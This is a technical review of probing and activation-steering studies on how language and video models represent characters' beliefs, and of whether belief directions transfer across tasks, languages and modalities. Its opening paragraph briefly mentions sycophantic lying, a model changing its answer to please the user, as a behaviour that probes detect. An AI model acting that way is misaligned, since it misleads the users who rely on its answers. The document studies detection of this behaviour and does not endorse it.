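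Fine-tuning may also reduce transfer. Probes trained on ordinary truth datasets detected sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to please the user, with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B's family and 0.62 in the chat version. Bortoletto and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes belief easier to decode within BigToM, but it could still make the belief directions of different tasks less similar. The transfer test should therefore include both the base and fine-tuned versions of a model.

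### Frozen belief probes on newer models

As of October 2026, no model released in 2025 or 2026 has a known score for a belief probe trained on one task and tested on another without retraining, though one may exist. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from that month, still presents the 2024 results on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B as its evidence that models represent beliefs. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) trains the same kind of probe on each attention head of a video model, LLaVA-Next-Video, and finds many heads that capture the protagonist's belief. This result, too, is within one task.

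The closest recent work is Steele, Wen and Han's study of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2. It tests transfer between stated and inferred beliefs by swapping activations between runs, not scoring a frozen probe. The stories follow a few short templates, and the model answers with a colour, or a material in one replication, so the study varies the evidence for a belief much more than the kind of question.

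The missing scores would take little work to produce and no new training. Zhu and colleagues already have probes for Forward Belief, Forward Action, Backward Belief and ToMi at the same heads of the same model. Testing each probe on all four tasks gives sixteen scores, four of which are in-task. The other twelve only require applying each probe to the activations from the other three tasks.

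## Testing whether a belief direction steers answers on other tasks

Zhu and colleagues took a direction from one task and used it to steer a model's answers on others, though they reported no frozen-probe scores across tasks. Bortoletto and colleagues also steered answers across tasks, using a different kind of vector and more models, and got much larger gains. Both sets of results are harder to interpret because a vector can raise a model's false-belief score just by making the model favour outdated answers.

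### Inference-time intervention and contrastive activation addition

Inference-time intervention acts on individual attention heads. Zhu and colleagues rank the heads by probe accuracy and keep the best ones. While the model produces its answer, they shift the output of each selected head along its probe's direction:

$$a_h \;\rightarrow\; a_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h.$$

Here $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ after it has brought in information from other tokens. The direction $\theta_h$ comes from the head's probe, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. The model adds the shifted output to the residual stream as usual. Heads the researchers did not select are unchanged.

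Multiplying by $\sigma$ puts the heads on a common scale. If $\theta$ has length 1 and the standard deviation is 0.2 in one head and 0.6 in another, $\alpha = 15$ shifts the first by 3 and the second by 9. Both shifts equal 15 standard deviations, far outside the range that ordinary text produces. Bortoletto and colleagues used strengths ($\alpha$) from 10 to 20 with this method. A changed answer therefore shows how the rest of the network responds to an extreme value, and is only indirect evidence of how it responds to ordinary ones.

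Contrastive activation addition acts on the whole residual stream at one layer. It uses the average difference (Section 1) between a completion $c^+$ that shows the wanted behaviour and a completion $c^-$ that shows the opposite. The researchers compute this vector, $v_l$, separately for each layer $l$ and add $\alpha v_l$ at every token position after the prompt. They don't need $\sigma$ to set the scale, because $v_l$ is the average difference itself and $\alpha = 1$ adds it once. The method also takes less compute, since for Llama-2-70B it needs 80 vectors, one per layer, while inference-time intervention needs 5,120 probes, one per head.

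What $v_l$ represents depends on the completions. If half the stories are true-belief, half are false-belief, and $c^+$ is always the correct answer, then features that only track reality roughly cancel, as they do for the difference of means in Section 4. The vector keeps whatever the correct answers have in common. Every correct answer in these stories is both "true as far as Noor knows" and "the right answer to the question", so $v_l$ could represent either.

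Zhu and colleagues mainly use the direction "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle". Adding this direction can push the model towards wrong answers in true-belief stories, as described in Section 3.

### Settings and controls

To apply a steering vector, researchers must choose a location and a strength as well as a direction. As with probes, a fair transfer test fixes both on the source task. Reporting the best of many settings on the target task would inflate the gain and would not show that the same intervention works on both tasks. Because the scale of activations may differ between tasks, researchers could add a second run that tunes only the strength, on a few target stories left out of the test.

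Four comparisons help to interpret the result:

- Random directions of the same length, at the same heads or layer, show how much any disturbance of that size matters. A single random run is not enough. In two experiments with random directions, DeepSeek-7B got 47% and 42% of the false-belief Forward Action questions right, compared with 48% when unsteered.
- The reversed direction, $-v$, should push answers the other way. If $v$ and $-v$ both raise false-belief accuracy, the vector probably works by disrupting a habit of the model.
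- A vector learned on the target task gives the in-task ceiling.
- A vector learned from right and wrong answers to questions that have nothing to do with belief tests whether the gain is specific to belief. If this vector works equally well, the belief vector may only be making the model more accurate in general.

### Separating bias from discrimination

Every BigToM question has an updated answer (almond milk in Noor's story) and an outdated one (oat milk). The updated answer is correct in the true-belief version, and the outdated one is correct in the false-belief version. A vector that makes a model choose the outdated answer more often will therefore raise the model's false-belief score, even if the model is no better at telling whether Noor saw the swap.

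Bias is the model's overall preference for one answer, and discrimination is how much its choice depends on what the character noticed. Let $t$ be its accuracy on the true-belief version and $f$ its accuracy on the false-belief version. If the model always picks one of the two options, it chooses the updated answer with frequency $t$ in the first version and $1 - f$ in the second. The difference between them is

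$$t - (1 - f) = t + f - 1.$$

This is zero for any model that ignores the version, whatever its bias. The average accuracy, $(t + f)/2$, contains the same information and equals 50% for such a model.

A fixed steering vector should affect bias more easily than discrimination. If the layers after the intervention were linear, adding the vector would change the model's preference for the outdated answer by the same amount in every story. To improve discrimination, the vector must have different effects in different stories, which could happen if a later nonlinear step lets it amplify a weak belief signal.

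The share of stories for which the model gets both versions right adds information that the average lacks. Suppose $t$ and $f$ are both 60%. The model might answer both versions correctly in 60% of stories and neither in the rest, or it might get both right in only 20% of stories and exactly one right in the other 80%. The average is the same, but the first model handles some stories reliably. In general,

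$$t + f - 1 \;\le\; \text{both correct} \;\le\; \min(t, f).$$

But a shift in bias can raise this score too. A model that ignores the version and chooses the outdated answer to each question with probability $q$ gets both versions right with probability $q(1 - q)$, which is 9% for $q = 0.1$ and 25% for $q = 0.5$. A vector that raised $q$ from 0.1 to 0.5 would nearly triple the both-correct score, even though the model still ignored the version.

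### Steering from Forward Belief to the other BigToM tasks

The table shows the results, in percentages, when Zhu and colleagues used the Forward Belief direction on the other two tasks. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Target task | Vector | True belief | False belief | Average | Both correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | Forward Action | none | 92 | 30 | 61 | 26 |
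| Mistral-7B | Forward Action | transferred | 90 | 40 | 65 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | Backward Belief | none | 91 | 22 | 56.5 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B | Backward Belief | transferred | 73 | 38 | 55.5 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Forward Action | none | 77 | 48 | 62.5 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Forward Action | transferred | 75 | 57 | 66 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Backward Belief | none | 64 | 50 | 57 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Backward Belief | transferred | 57 | 57 | 57 | 28 |

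Zhu and colleagues conclude that the directions generalise across tasks. False-belief accuracy rose in all four cases, but average accuracy rose only on Forward Action, by about 4 points for each model. On Backward Belief, Mistral-7B gained 16 points on false belief and lost 18 on true belief, which looks like a shift in bias. DeepSeek-7B gained 7 points on false belief and lost 7 on true belief.

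Even the average can rise without better discrimination. Suppose the model's preference for the outdated answer varies from story to story along a bell curve, with one curve for each version, and the model gives the outdated answer whenever its preference exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is far from the midpoint between the curves, moving it towards the middle gains more right answers in one version than it loses in the other. Signal detection theory measures discrimination by the distance between the curves in standard deviations,

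$$d' = z(t) + z(f),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. A pure shift in bias leaves $d'$ unchanged.

For Mistral-7B on Forward Action, the unsteered model has $d' = 1.41 - 0.52 \approx 0.88$. With that $d'$, a false-belief accuracy of 40% goes with a true-belief accuracy of 87%. The steered model scored 90%, so only three points are left for better discrimination to explain. The same calculation for all four cases gives:

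| Model and target task | True belief expected from a shift in bias alone | True belief observed | Average with an in-task vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, Forward Action | 87 | 90 | 64.5 |
| Mistral-7B, Backward Belief | 81 | 73 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B, Forward Action | 70 | 75 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B, Backward Belief | 57 | 57 | 60 |

The calculation assumes that the two curves have equal width and that every answer is valid. But stronger steering produced more answers in an unusable format, which count as errors in both versions, so the calculation may understate discrimination a little. With that caveat, transfer to Forward Action improved discrimination slightly, if at all, and transfer to Backward Belief didn't improve it.

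The last column shows the in-task ceilings. On Forward Action, the transferred vector did as well as Mistral-7B's own Forward Action vector (65% and 64.5%) and recovered 70% of the available gain for DeepSeek-7B. This is consistent with a shared direction, but the comparison has little power because the gains are so small. On Backward Belief, Mistral-7B's in-task vector lowered the average from 56.5% to 52.5%. There was no gain to transfer, so the result provides very little evidence about whether the two tasks share a representation of belief.

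Zhu and colleagues tested Forward Belief on 100 stories. If they also used 100 for Forward Action, Mistral-7B gained 10 correct answers on false belief and lost 2 on true belief. If those 12 answers were the only ones that changed, a sign test gives $p \approx 0.04$. The evidence is weaker if other answers changed in both directions and cancelled out.

Steering helped more on Forward Belief, the task that supplied the direction. Mistral-7B's average rose from 64% to 75.5%, and its true-belief accuracy was 85%, compared with the 79% that a pure shift would give. DeepSeek-7B's average rose from 60% to 68.5%, and its true-belief accuracy was 63%, compared with 46% for a pure shift. So the method can improve discrimination, at least on this task.

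Subtracting the oracle probe's direction had a similar but weaker effect on Mistral-7B. Each task's vectors came from its own probes. The subtraction raised false-belief accuracy in Forward Belief from 33% to 49% and left Forward Action almost unchanged. False-belief accuracy alone would be misleading in Backward Belief, where it rose by 15 points and the both-correct score rose from 16% to 26%, but true-belief accuracy fell from 91% to 50% and average accuracy fell from 56.5% to 43.5%.

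### ToMi and unrelated benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues also applied the Forward Belief heads and directions to ToMi, which is a much larger change than moving between BigToM's tasks. The transferred directions raised Mistral-7B's false-belief accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0%, while random directions gave 63.3%. Accuracy over all questions rose from 66.0% to 67.9%, compared with 64.3% for random directions.

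The two gains together say something about the remaining questions. If false-belief questions make up a share $s$ of the test and the others change by $g$ points on average, then

$$7.2\,s + g\,(1 - s) = 1.9.$$

Accuracy on the other questions fell if $s$ is greater than $1.9/7.2 \approx 26\%$. If $s$ is one third, it fell by about 0.8 points, which would be a small loss next to a 7-point gain and a better tradeoff than on Backward Belief. But the other questions include controls about where the object is or was, so the total doesn't give accuracy on the true-belief questions alone, which would settle whether the gain is a bias. There is also no in-task vector for comparison.

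I think the ToMi result is the more encouraging of these transfer results, because ToMi's different template rules out several shortcuts that BigToM's tasks share. But the direction could still represent outdated information rather than belief, since the correct answer to a ToMi false-belief question is also where the object used to be.

To check for side effects, the team ran the steered model on unrelated benchmarks:

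| Benchmark | What it tests | Unsteered | Random | Belief direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.5 | 57.6 | 57.7 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 70.0 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 58.8 | 59.2 | 58.9 |
| QNLI | Whether a passage answers a question | 62.5 | 63.1 | 63.0 |

The direction doesn't damage the model's general abilities or make it more accurate at everything. But none of these benchmarks involves outdated or conflicting information. The false-photograph and false-sign stories from Section 3 would be a better test of whether the direction is specific to belief.

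### Larger gains with one vector in Llama-2

Bortoletto and colleagues computed contrastive vectors on Forward Belief, using the same split of stories as Zhu's team, and applied them to all three BigToM tasks. They compared the probabilities of the two answers instead of reading the model's generated text, which avoids invalid answers. The table gives the percentage of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly, before and after steering.

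| Model | Forward Belief (in-task) | Forward Action | Backward Belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 44 → 54 | 44 → 54 | 44 → 54 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 55 → 57 | 37 → 53 | 55 → 57 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35 → 66 | 37 → 55 | 33 → 59 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 47 → 91 | 38 → 54 | 31 → 87 |
| Llama-2-70B | 78 → 95 | 48 → 73 | 32 → 83 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 56 → 89 | 52 → 60 | 52 → 80 |

The gain from 31% to 87% for Llama-2-13B-chat on Backward Belief is the strongest published case for transfer. With inference-time intervention, the same model reached only 48%. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that their vectors are general, but their appendix lists a separate strength and layer for each score. On Backward Belief, Llama-2-13B-chat's true-belief score of 97% comes from layer 10 and its false-belief score of 94% comes from layer 12. The two scores therefore come from different interventions,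 and averaging them would overstate what a single vector can do.

The both-correct score for this case has the same settings as the false-belief score (strength 1.5 at layer 12), so the two scores can be combined to estimate true-belief accuracy. The model gets 94% of false-belief questions right and both versions right in 87% of stories, so its true-belief accuracy must be between 87% and 93%. Its average over the two question types is then at least 90.5%, compared with 60% without steering. A shift towards outdated answers can't produce that increase, because it would have lowered true-belief accuracy.

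The smaller gains are less certain because the pattern of settings suggests that the team picked the best one separately for each score. In two cells of the contrastive results, the chosen strength is 0, which means no steering. When 0 is an option, the best score can never fall below the unsteered one, so a harmful transfer would appear as no change. For a 13-billion-parameter model, three strengths at 40 layers already make 120 candidates, many more than for inference-time intervention, for which the appendix lists only a few strengths. This wider search could explain some of the difference between the two methods.

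However, most of the layers chosen for the three tasks are close together. For Llama-2-13B-chat, all are between layers 10 and 13, and for Llama-2-70B, eight of the nine are between 16 and 19. A layer chosen on Forward Belief and used for the other tasks might therefore have done nearly as well. The closeness of the layers is modest evidence that the relevant information is in the same part of the network in all three tasks.

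In other settings, the vector probably acts on the answer tokens themselves, because it is applied at the last layer, after which the model does little or no computation. Llama-2-13B's both-correct score on Forward Action comes from layer 39, the last of its 40 layers when counting from 0. Llama-2-7B's best false-belief scores on Forward Belief and Backward Belief come from layer 31, the last of 32.

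### A fixed answer letter

Without steering, Llama-2-7B, Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B all score exactly 44% in all nine columns of results (true belief, false belief and both correct, on each of the three tasks). Identical scores on such different questions would be very unlikely if the models were actually answering them, even badly.

The likely reason is that these models always choose the same letter. Suppose the correct answer is option (a) in 44% of stories, and each story's correct answer has the same letter in its true-belief and false-belief versions. A model that always chooses (a) then gets both versions right in 44% of stories and neither right in the rest. A model that always chooses (b) gets both right in 56%. Llama-2-7B-chat scores 56%, 56% and 55% on both Forward Belief and Backward Belief, close to what always choosing (b) would give.

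If so, a model can get a both-correct score of 56% by sticking to one letter, compared with 25% by guessing independently, which makes the score much less useful as a control. Steering Llama-2-7B from 44% to 54% would then be no evidence of better belief attribution. The same applies to Llama-2-13B-chat's 54% on Forward Action, although its separate true-belief and false-belief scores are higher. The Backward Belief results for the 13B-chat and both 70B models are well above 56%.

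A letter bias can also hide a model's ability to identify the correct answer. Suppose a model scores the correct option 1 point higher than the other, but adds 3 points to whichever option is labelled (a), so it always chooses (a). A vector that subtracts those 3 points would make every answer correct in both versions, although it contains no information about belief. Large gains on both true belief and false belief could therefore come from removing a letter bias.

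A steering vector may change accuracy by correcting a model's bias toward one answer letter. To test for this, researchers can report accuracy before and after steering, separately for questions whose correct answer is (a) and those whose correct answer is (b). They can also show each question twice with the options swapped. If the vector mostly narrows the accuracy gap between the two letters, it has corrected that bias.

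Bortoletto and colleagues ran BigToM's control task from Section 3, in which an irrelevant event replaces the change in the world. Steering improved the scores of all 12 models, raising Llama-2-13B-chat's from 84% to 97%. They take this as evidence that steering doesn't harm other abilities. But nobody in these stories has a false belief, so the improvement could equally mean that the vector makes correct answers more likely in general or fixes a problem with the format.

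For all 12 models, the control scores before and after steering, and the strengths and layers, are identical to those in the Forward Belief true-belief column. An exact match across 12 models is suspicious, although the answers could have come out the same because both sets of stories have true beliefs. The control may repeat the true-belief results instead of providing a separate test.

In the larger models, the transferred vectors worked better on Backward Belief than on Forward Action. Backward Belief has the same question and answer options as Forward Belief, word for word, and differs only in the evidence. In Forward Action, the evidence is the same as in Forward Belief, but the answer options are actions. The vector may therefore depend on the wording of the answers. Alternatively, the model may represent the character's belief correctly but fail to predict what the character will do.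 An in-task vector for Forward Action would help to choose between these explanations by showing how much steering can improve performance on that task.

### Steering Gemma-3-4B

The same question about bias arises with newer models. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) applied contrastive activation addition to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model that Google released in 2025. They built the vectors from 752 Forward Belief examples, half true-belief and half false-belief, each with a correct and an incorrect completion. They then tested the steered model on 1,000 false-belief items, with the answer options in random order.

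Steering raised accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. It corrected 217 answers, but the net gain was only 142, so it must also have made 75 right answers wrong. That is 32% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones. If steering had only replaced some answers with random guesses, the two rates would be about equal. The vector therefore shifted answers somewhat toward the outdated one, but without true-belief scores we can't tell whether it improved discrimination.

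Chulo and Joshi do not report a random-vector control or transfer to another task. Even the in-task result may be inflated, because BigToM has only 200 underlying stories, so the training examples and the 1,000 test items probably overlap in content.

They mainly wanted to know what else steering changes inside the model. They trained probes for 45 "cognitive actions", such as perceiving emotions or questioning an assumption, on short first-person texts that Gemma-3-4B had written. After steering, the emotion probes fired in more layers and several analytical ones in fewer. They conclude that emotional processing mediates the improvement.

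That conclusion doesn't follow from the experiment. If a steering vector shifts activations by $\alpha v$, the score of a linear probe with weights $w$ at that layer changes by $\alpha\, w \cdot v$, whether or not the model uses what the probe measures. Any overlap between the belief vector and an emotion probe would produce the reported pattern. To test for mediation, one could remove the part of the vector that lies along the emotion probes and see whether the gain in accuracy disappears.

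### Why steering works on some tasks and not others

Steering vectors are unreliable for many behaviours, so a failure on a belief task need not have anything to do with belief. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied contrastive activation addition in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. He found two properties of the training data that predict reliable steering. One is how closely the differences $d_i = x(p_i, c_i^+) - x(p_i, c_i^-)$ from individual examples agree with the vector:

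$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(d_i, v).$$

The other is how well the vector's direction separates the activations of positive and negative examples. Both are easy to compute before a transfer test.

Belief stories may do badly on the first measure. Suppose activations have one direction $m$ for "correct for the protagonist" and a perpendicular direction $r$ for "fits reality". The difference between the correct and incorrect completions is then $m + r$ in true-belief stories and $m - r$ in false-belief stories. The average over a balanced set is $m$, the intended direction. But if $r$ is three times as long as $m$, each individual difference has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ with that average. The strong reality signal in Mistral-7B makes such a large $r$ quite plausible. Computing the agreement separately for true-belief and false-belief stories would show whether the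 differences in the two conditions point in opposing directions.

Braun also found that, for the same behaviour, vectors built from different kinds of training prompt pointed in different directions but performed similarly. Successful steering is therefore weaker evidence that two tasks share a single representation. A Forward Belief vector could steer Forward Action well even if Forward Action's own vector pointed in a different direction, because several directions can push later layers towards the same answer.

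Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied transfer more directly, though for a different behaviour, in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that suggested a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor, and tried to steer the models to mention the cue in their written reasoning. They tested two Gemma-3 models and Qwen-3.5 9B, using every pairing of four training cues with four test cues, and of three training datasets with three test datasets.

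The effect of steering depended much more on the dataset being steered than on the dataset the vector came from. When Gemma-3 12B was steered with vectors from the same dataset, it mentioned the professor more often, by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on reasoning problems (BBH) and 6 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Vectors from other datasets had similar effects on each target. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from BBH and MMLU worked on GPQA even though they had no effect on their own datasets. One Gemma vector transferred well even though it pointed in a different direction from the others.

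Nguyen and colleagues distinguish between whether steering works at all in a setting and whether a vector from another setting works there. This distinction helps explain the belief results. In Mistral-7B, even the vector built from Backward Belief itself didn't improve average accuracy on that task, so transfer failed there because this method could not steer the task. In Llama-2-13B-chat, Backward Belief may simply be easy to steer, perhaps with many different vectors.

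Both belief studies took their transferred vectors from Forward Belief only, which gives one row of the source-by-target matrix. One row can't separate the effect of the source from that of the target. Vectors from Forward Action, Backward Belief and ToMi would fill in the other rows. The most useful addition would be a row for a source task that doesn't involve beliefs, such as correct and incorrect answers to geography questions. If the geography vector also raised Llama-2-13B-chat from 31% to about 87% on Backward Belief, that would be evidence about how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

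## Testing across languages and from text to video

Changing the language and moving from text to video are the most demanding transfer tests because they leave the fewest surface cues for a probe to use. A probe that has learned the words "does not see" can succeed on any English story that contains them, but those words don't appear in a Japanese translation. A video doesn't include the sentence at all, so the model has to infer from details such as a closed door whether the character noticed the change.

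### What a translation removes and what it keeps

Translating Noor's story into German changes the words but keeps the events, their order, the negation in the same sentence, and the values of $u$ (she missed the change) and $r$ (the statement fits reality). A multilingual model may represent "does not see" and "sieht nicht" in much the same way, so a direction for unnoticed events could transfer to German without representing belief. Researchers should therefore combine the new language with the changes from Section 3, for instance by training on English stories about missed swaps and testing on Japanese stories about wrong labels.

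Researchers can follow the procedure from Section 4, freezing a probe from one language and scoring it in the others. A new language adds three steps:

1. Translate every story and keep its labels. Put all translations of a story on the same side of the training and test split, as Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, do with parallel maths problems.
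2. Check the translations and the model's competence in the target language.
3. Repeat the test with a concept that is already known to cross languages in the same model.

*XToM* is suitable for testing transfer across languages. It has 15,115 questions in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese, including 3,235 from ToMi. GPT-4o produced the first translations, and three annotators per language corrected them. The team replaced English names with numbered persons because names can affect a model's answers.

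Correcting GPT-4o's German ToMi stories raised their average human rating from 94.1 to 99.3 out of 100. Their BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, barely changed, going from 0.913 to 0.911. An automatic score is not enough to check these stories, because one wrong verb can turn a false-belief story into a true-belief one.

Even an accurate translation can give away the answer. Mandarin has a verb for "think", *yǐwéi*, which usually implies that the thought is mistaken. If a translator uses it only where the character is wrong, a probe can predict the label from the verb. Multi-ToM, another multilingual benchmark, relies on automatic translation, and its makers checked many samples by translating them back. That check could miss *yǐwéi*, because the verb would be translated back as plain "think".

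Researchers can test competence by asking about facts as well as beliefs, since errors on the fact questions would suggest that the model misread the story. *XToM* illustrates this with a story for which models report the object's real location correctly in every language but disagree about where the character thinks it is. Another complication is that some models reproduced ToMi stories or their patterns, which suggests that they had seen them in training. If a model has memorised the English stories but not the Japanese ones, an English probe may rely on something that Japanese activations lack.

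### A concept that crosses languages

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a belief probe or steering vector in one language and tested it in another. *XToM* and Multi-ToM score only the models' answers.

*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the best template, though it studies a different concept. The researchers trained linear probes to detect questions with false premises, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?". They trained one probe for each of eight languages, using the last token of each question, and tested every probe in all eight languages, which gives 64 scores per layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, released in 2024, transfer was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. Even at layer 19, the English probe's accuracy fell from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer.

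That drop probably overstates the difference between the two directions. Xiao and colleagues report that probes do better within languages that have plenty of training text, so the Khmer ceiling should be below 89%. If it were 82%, for example, the English probe would achieve $(79-50)/(82-50) \approx 91\%$ of the possible gain over chance.

They also tried two ways of aligning the languages without using labels. Mean-shifting moves the target activations so that their average $\mu_t$ coincides with the source average $\mu_s$. For a linear probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$,

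$$w \cdot (x + \mu_s - \mu_t) + b = w \cdot x + \left[\,b + w \cdot (\mu_s - \mu_t)\,\right].$$

The right-hand side is the same probe with a different threshold. Mean-shifting therefore leaves the probe's direction unchanged, which makes it a fair correction in a transfer test. It also removes the effect of constant differences between languages, such as the different full stop at the end of a Chinese sentence.

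The other method, linear projection, is much more powerful. It takes activations for the same texts in both languages, $X_s$ and $X_t$, and finds the matrix $W$ that minimises $\lVert X_s - X_t W \rVert^2$. Xiao and colleagues found that this largely closed the gap between languages. But applying the source probe, with weights $w$, to $X_t W$ is the same as applying the weights $Ww$ to $X_t$. By the algebra of least squares, $Ww$ is the weight vector that best predicts the source probe's scores from the target activations. The projection in effect trains a new probe in the target language, using the source probe's scores as labels. Success would show that belief can be decoded in both languages, but not that it lies along the same direction in both.

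False-premise probes can be the comparison in step 3. If they transfer from English to Japanese but belief probes do not, Japanese text in general is unlikely to be the problem. Experimenters could also use them to choose the layer for the belief test before looking at any Japanese belief labels.

These experiments also show that a model's activations can contain information that it often fails to use in its answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handled only 8% of false-premise questions correctly in Khmer, compared with 31% in English. A hint that the premise might be false raised these figures to 12% and 42%. A belief probe might likewise work in a language where the model answers belief questions badly.

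Other concepts can also transfer between languages. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that directions for refusing harmful requests transferred strongly between English and Chinese within one model. But according to *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), models process factual questions mainly in the language of the input, which limits their access to facts learned in another language. This may be less of a problem for belief, because the story supplies all the facts the model needs.

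Steering across languages needs one more control, because a vector can raise accuracy by improving how the model handles the language. Kirtane and Huang computed the average difference in activations between parallel texts in English and a target language. They added it to the activations of English worked examples before Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered maths problems in the target language. Average accuracy rose from 61.0% to 65.9%, compared with 62.4% for a random vector of the same length and 63.6% for the vector of the language most closely related to the target. So an English belief vector that improves answers in French should do better than both a random vector and a French language vector.

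### Replacing the story with a video

Testing whether a probe transfers from text to video requires a model that accepts both. Researchers can present the same event as a written story and as a silent clip, follow each with the same written statement, and record the activations at the statement's last token. They can then train a probe on the stories and test it on the clips without retraining it. Because the statement is the same in both cases, any difference in the activations comes from the story or clip before it.

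Training a probe on video clips and testing it on text is at least as useful as the reverse. A probe trained only on clips cannot have learned to detect the written phrase "does not see", so its success on text would rule out that shortcut. It could still have learned to detect closed doors, so the clips should vary in how the character misses the event.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* introduces GridToM, a dataset whose structure suits this test. Each clip shows a grid with three coloured rooms and two triangular agents. The white agent enters the red room while the yellow agent watches. The yellow agent then goes into the green room, and the white agent moves to the purple room. The yellow agent sees this move if it has left its door open. If it has closed the door, it should still believe that the white agent is in the red room. The dataset has 1,296 clips with written captions,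 half for each condition.

The captions state that the yellow agent "cannot see anything happening outside the green room". A text probe could exploit that sentence, and only the video-only condition removes it. The models failed in that condition. The five models tested on video alone scored between −1.0 and 2.4 percentage points on the measure of discrimination from Section 5, where zero means that the door made no difference to their answers. GPT-4o scored zero. People scored 84.4 points, after the researchers had told them that closed doors block the view.

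The models had trouble understanding the video itself. Even with captions, LLaVA-Next-Video-7B correctly answered only 37% of simple questions about how many agents there were, what colours they were and which rooms they entered. Qwen2-VL-7B answered 69% correctly. A failed transfer to video in these models would therefore be weak evidence about how they represent belief.

### Steering in GridToM

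The team steered both models with inference-time intervention. The table gives first-order results in percentages, before and after steering. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Input | True belief | False belief | Both correct | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Next-Video-7B | video and captions | 53.2 → 63.8 | 42.8 → 51.6 | 0.8 → 22.0 | −4.0 → 15.4 |
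| Qwen2-VL-7B | video and captions | 26.6 → 60.4 | 97.0 → 97.4 | 23.6 → 31.2 | 23.6 → 57.8 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video-7B | video only | 50.8 → 54.4 | 48.2 → 51.2 | 0.4 → 16.4 | −1.0 → 5.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | video only | 52.2 → 53.8 | 48.6 → 52.2 | 5.2 → 18.6 | 0.8 → 6.0 |

With captions, steering made the models' answers depend more on what the yellow agent could see. But the scores for steered Qwen2-VL are inconsistent with each other. A model that gets 60.4% of true-belief and 97.4% of false-belief questions right must get both right in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the published figure is 31.2%. The scores may come from different settings.

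The large rise in both-correct scores on video alone may mean little. The two versions of a GridToM scene have opposite answers, so a model that ignores the door and gives the same answer to both gets exactly one right. LLaVA's initial score of 0.4% fits this pattern. If steering merely made its answers more random, the score would rise towards 25%. Average accuracy rose by about 3 points for each model, with a sampling error of about 1.6 points on each average.

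The probe's labels are also a concern. In the false-belief condition, the positive examples show the scene as the protagonist sees it, with everything beyond the closed door hidden, and the negative examples show the full scene. A probe can therefore separate them by detecting whether part of the picture is missing.

The team learned directions separately for first-order and second-order questions. They also trained new probes on MMToM-QA, a dataset of household videos, but did not test steering on it. GridToM therefore provides no evidence that a direction transfers from one task to another. The video-only runs would be a limited transfer test if they reused directions learned with captions, but the paper does not make clear whether they did.

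### Goals, beliefs and actions in first-person video

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Only ToM*, dispense with captions altogether. They use EgoToM, a set of real first-person videos with multiple-choice questions about the camera wearer's goal, belief and next action. Their intervention combines two parts:

- The visual part is the average difference between activations for the original video and for a copy with small pixel changes designed to make the model answer wrongly.
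- The reasoning part moves activations for wrong answers towards those for the right answer. Small trained networks compute this shift from the current activations, so it is not one fixed vector.

Liu and colleagues conclude that visual attention is similar across the three question types, while the representations used for reasoning differ between types but are coherent within each. They therefore use one shared set of attention heads for the visual part and learn the reasoning part separately for each question type.

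This evidence against a shared belief variable is weaker than it may seem. The visual contrast compares an intact video with an altered one for every question type, so its results should be similar across types. The reasoning contrast compares right and wrong answers, which are about goals for one question type and next actions for another. The evidence for divergence comes from maps of probe accuracy and plots of activations, rather than from scores for a frozen probe on another question type.

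The steering results suggest that the shared visual part contributes little to answering belief questions in the smaller models. The table gives accuracy on these questions as percentages.

| Model | Unsteered | Random | Visual part | Reasoning part | Both parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Next-Video-7B | 38.9 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 40.6 | 42.0 |
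| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.6 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 50.9 | 59.8 |

People score about 72% on these questions, but answering them does not require recognizing a false belief. In one video, the camera wearer is assembling a computer, and the right answer is that he believes it needs more components, which is also true. A direction that represents what is true would therefore work as well as one that represents what he believes.

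The supplement does test transfer. Liu and colleagues applied the intervention learned on EgoToM to MMToM-QA without retraining, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B with video as the only input. Accuracy on belief questions rose from 47.0% to 64.3%. An intervention learned on MMToM-QA itself raised it to 70.7%, so the transferred one achieved $17.3/23.7 \approx 73\%$ of that gain.

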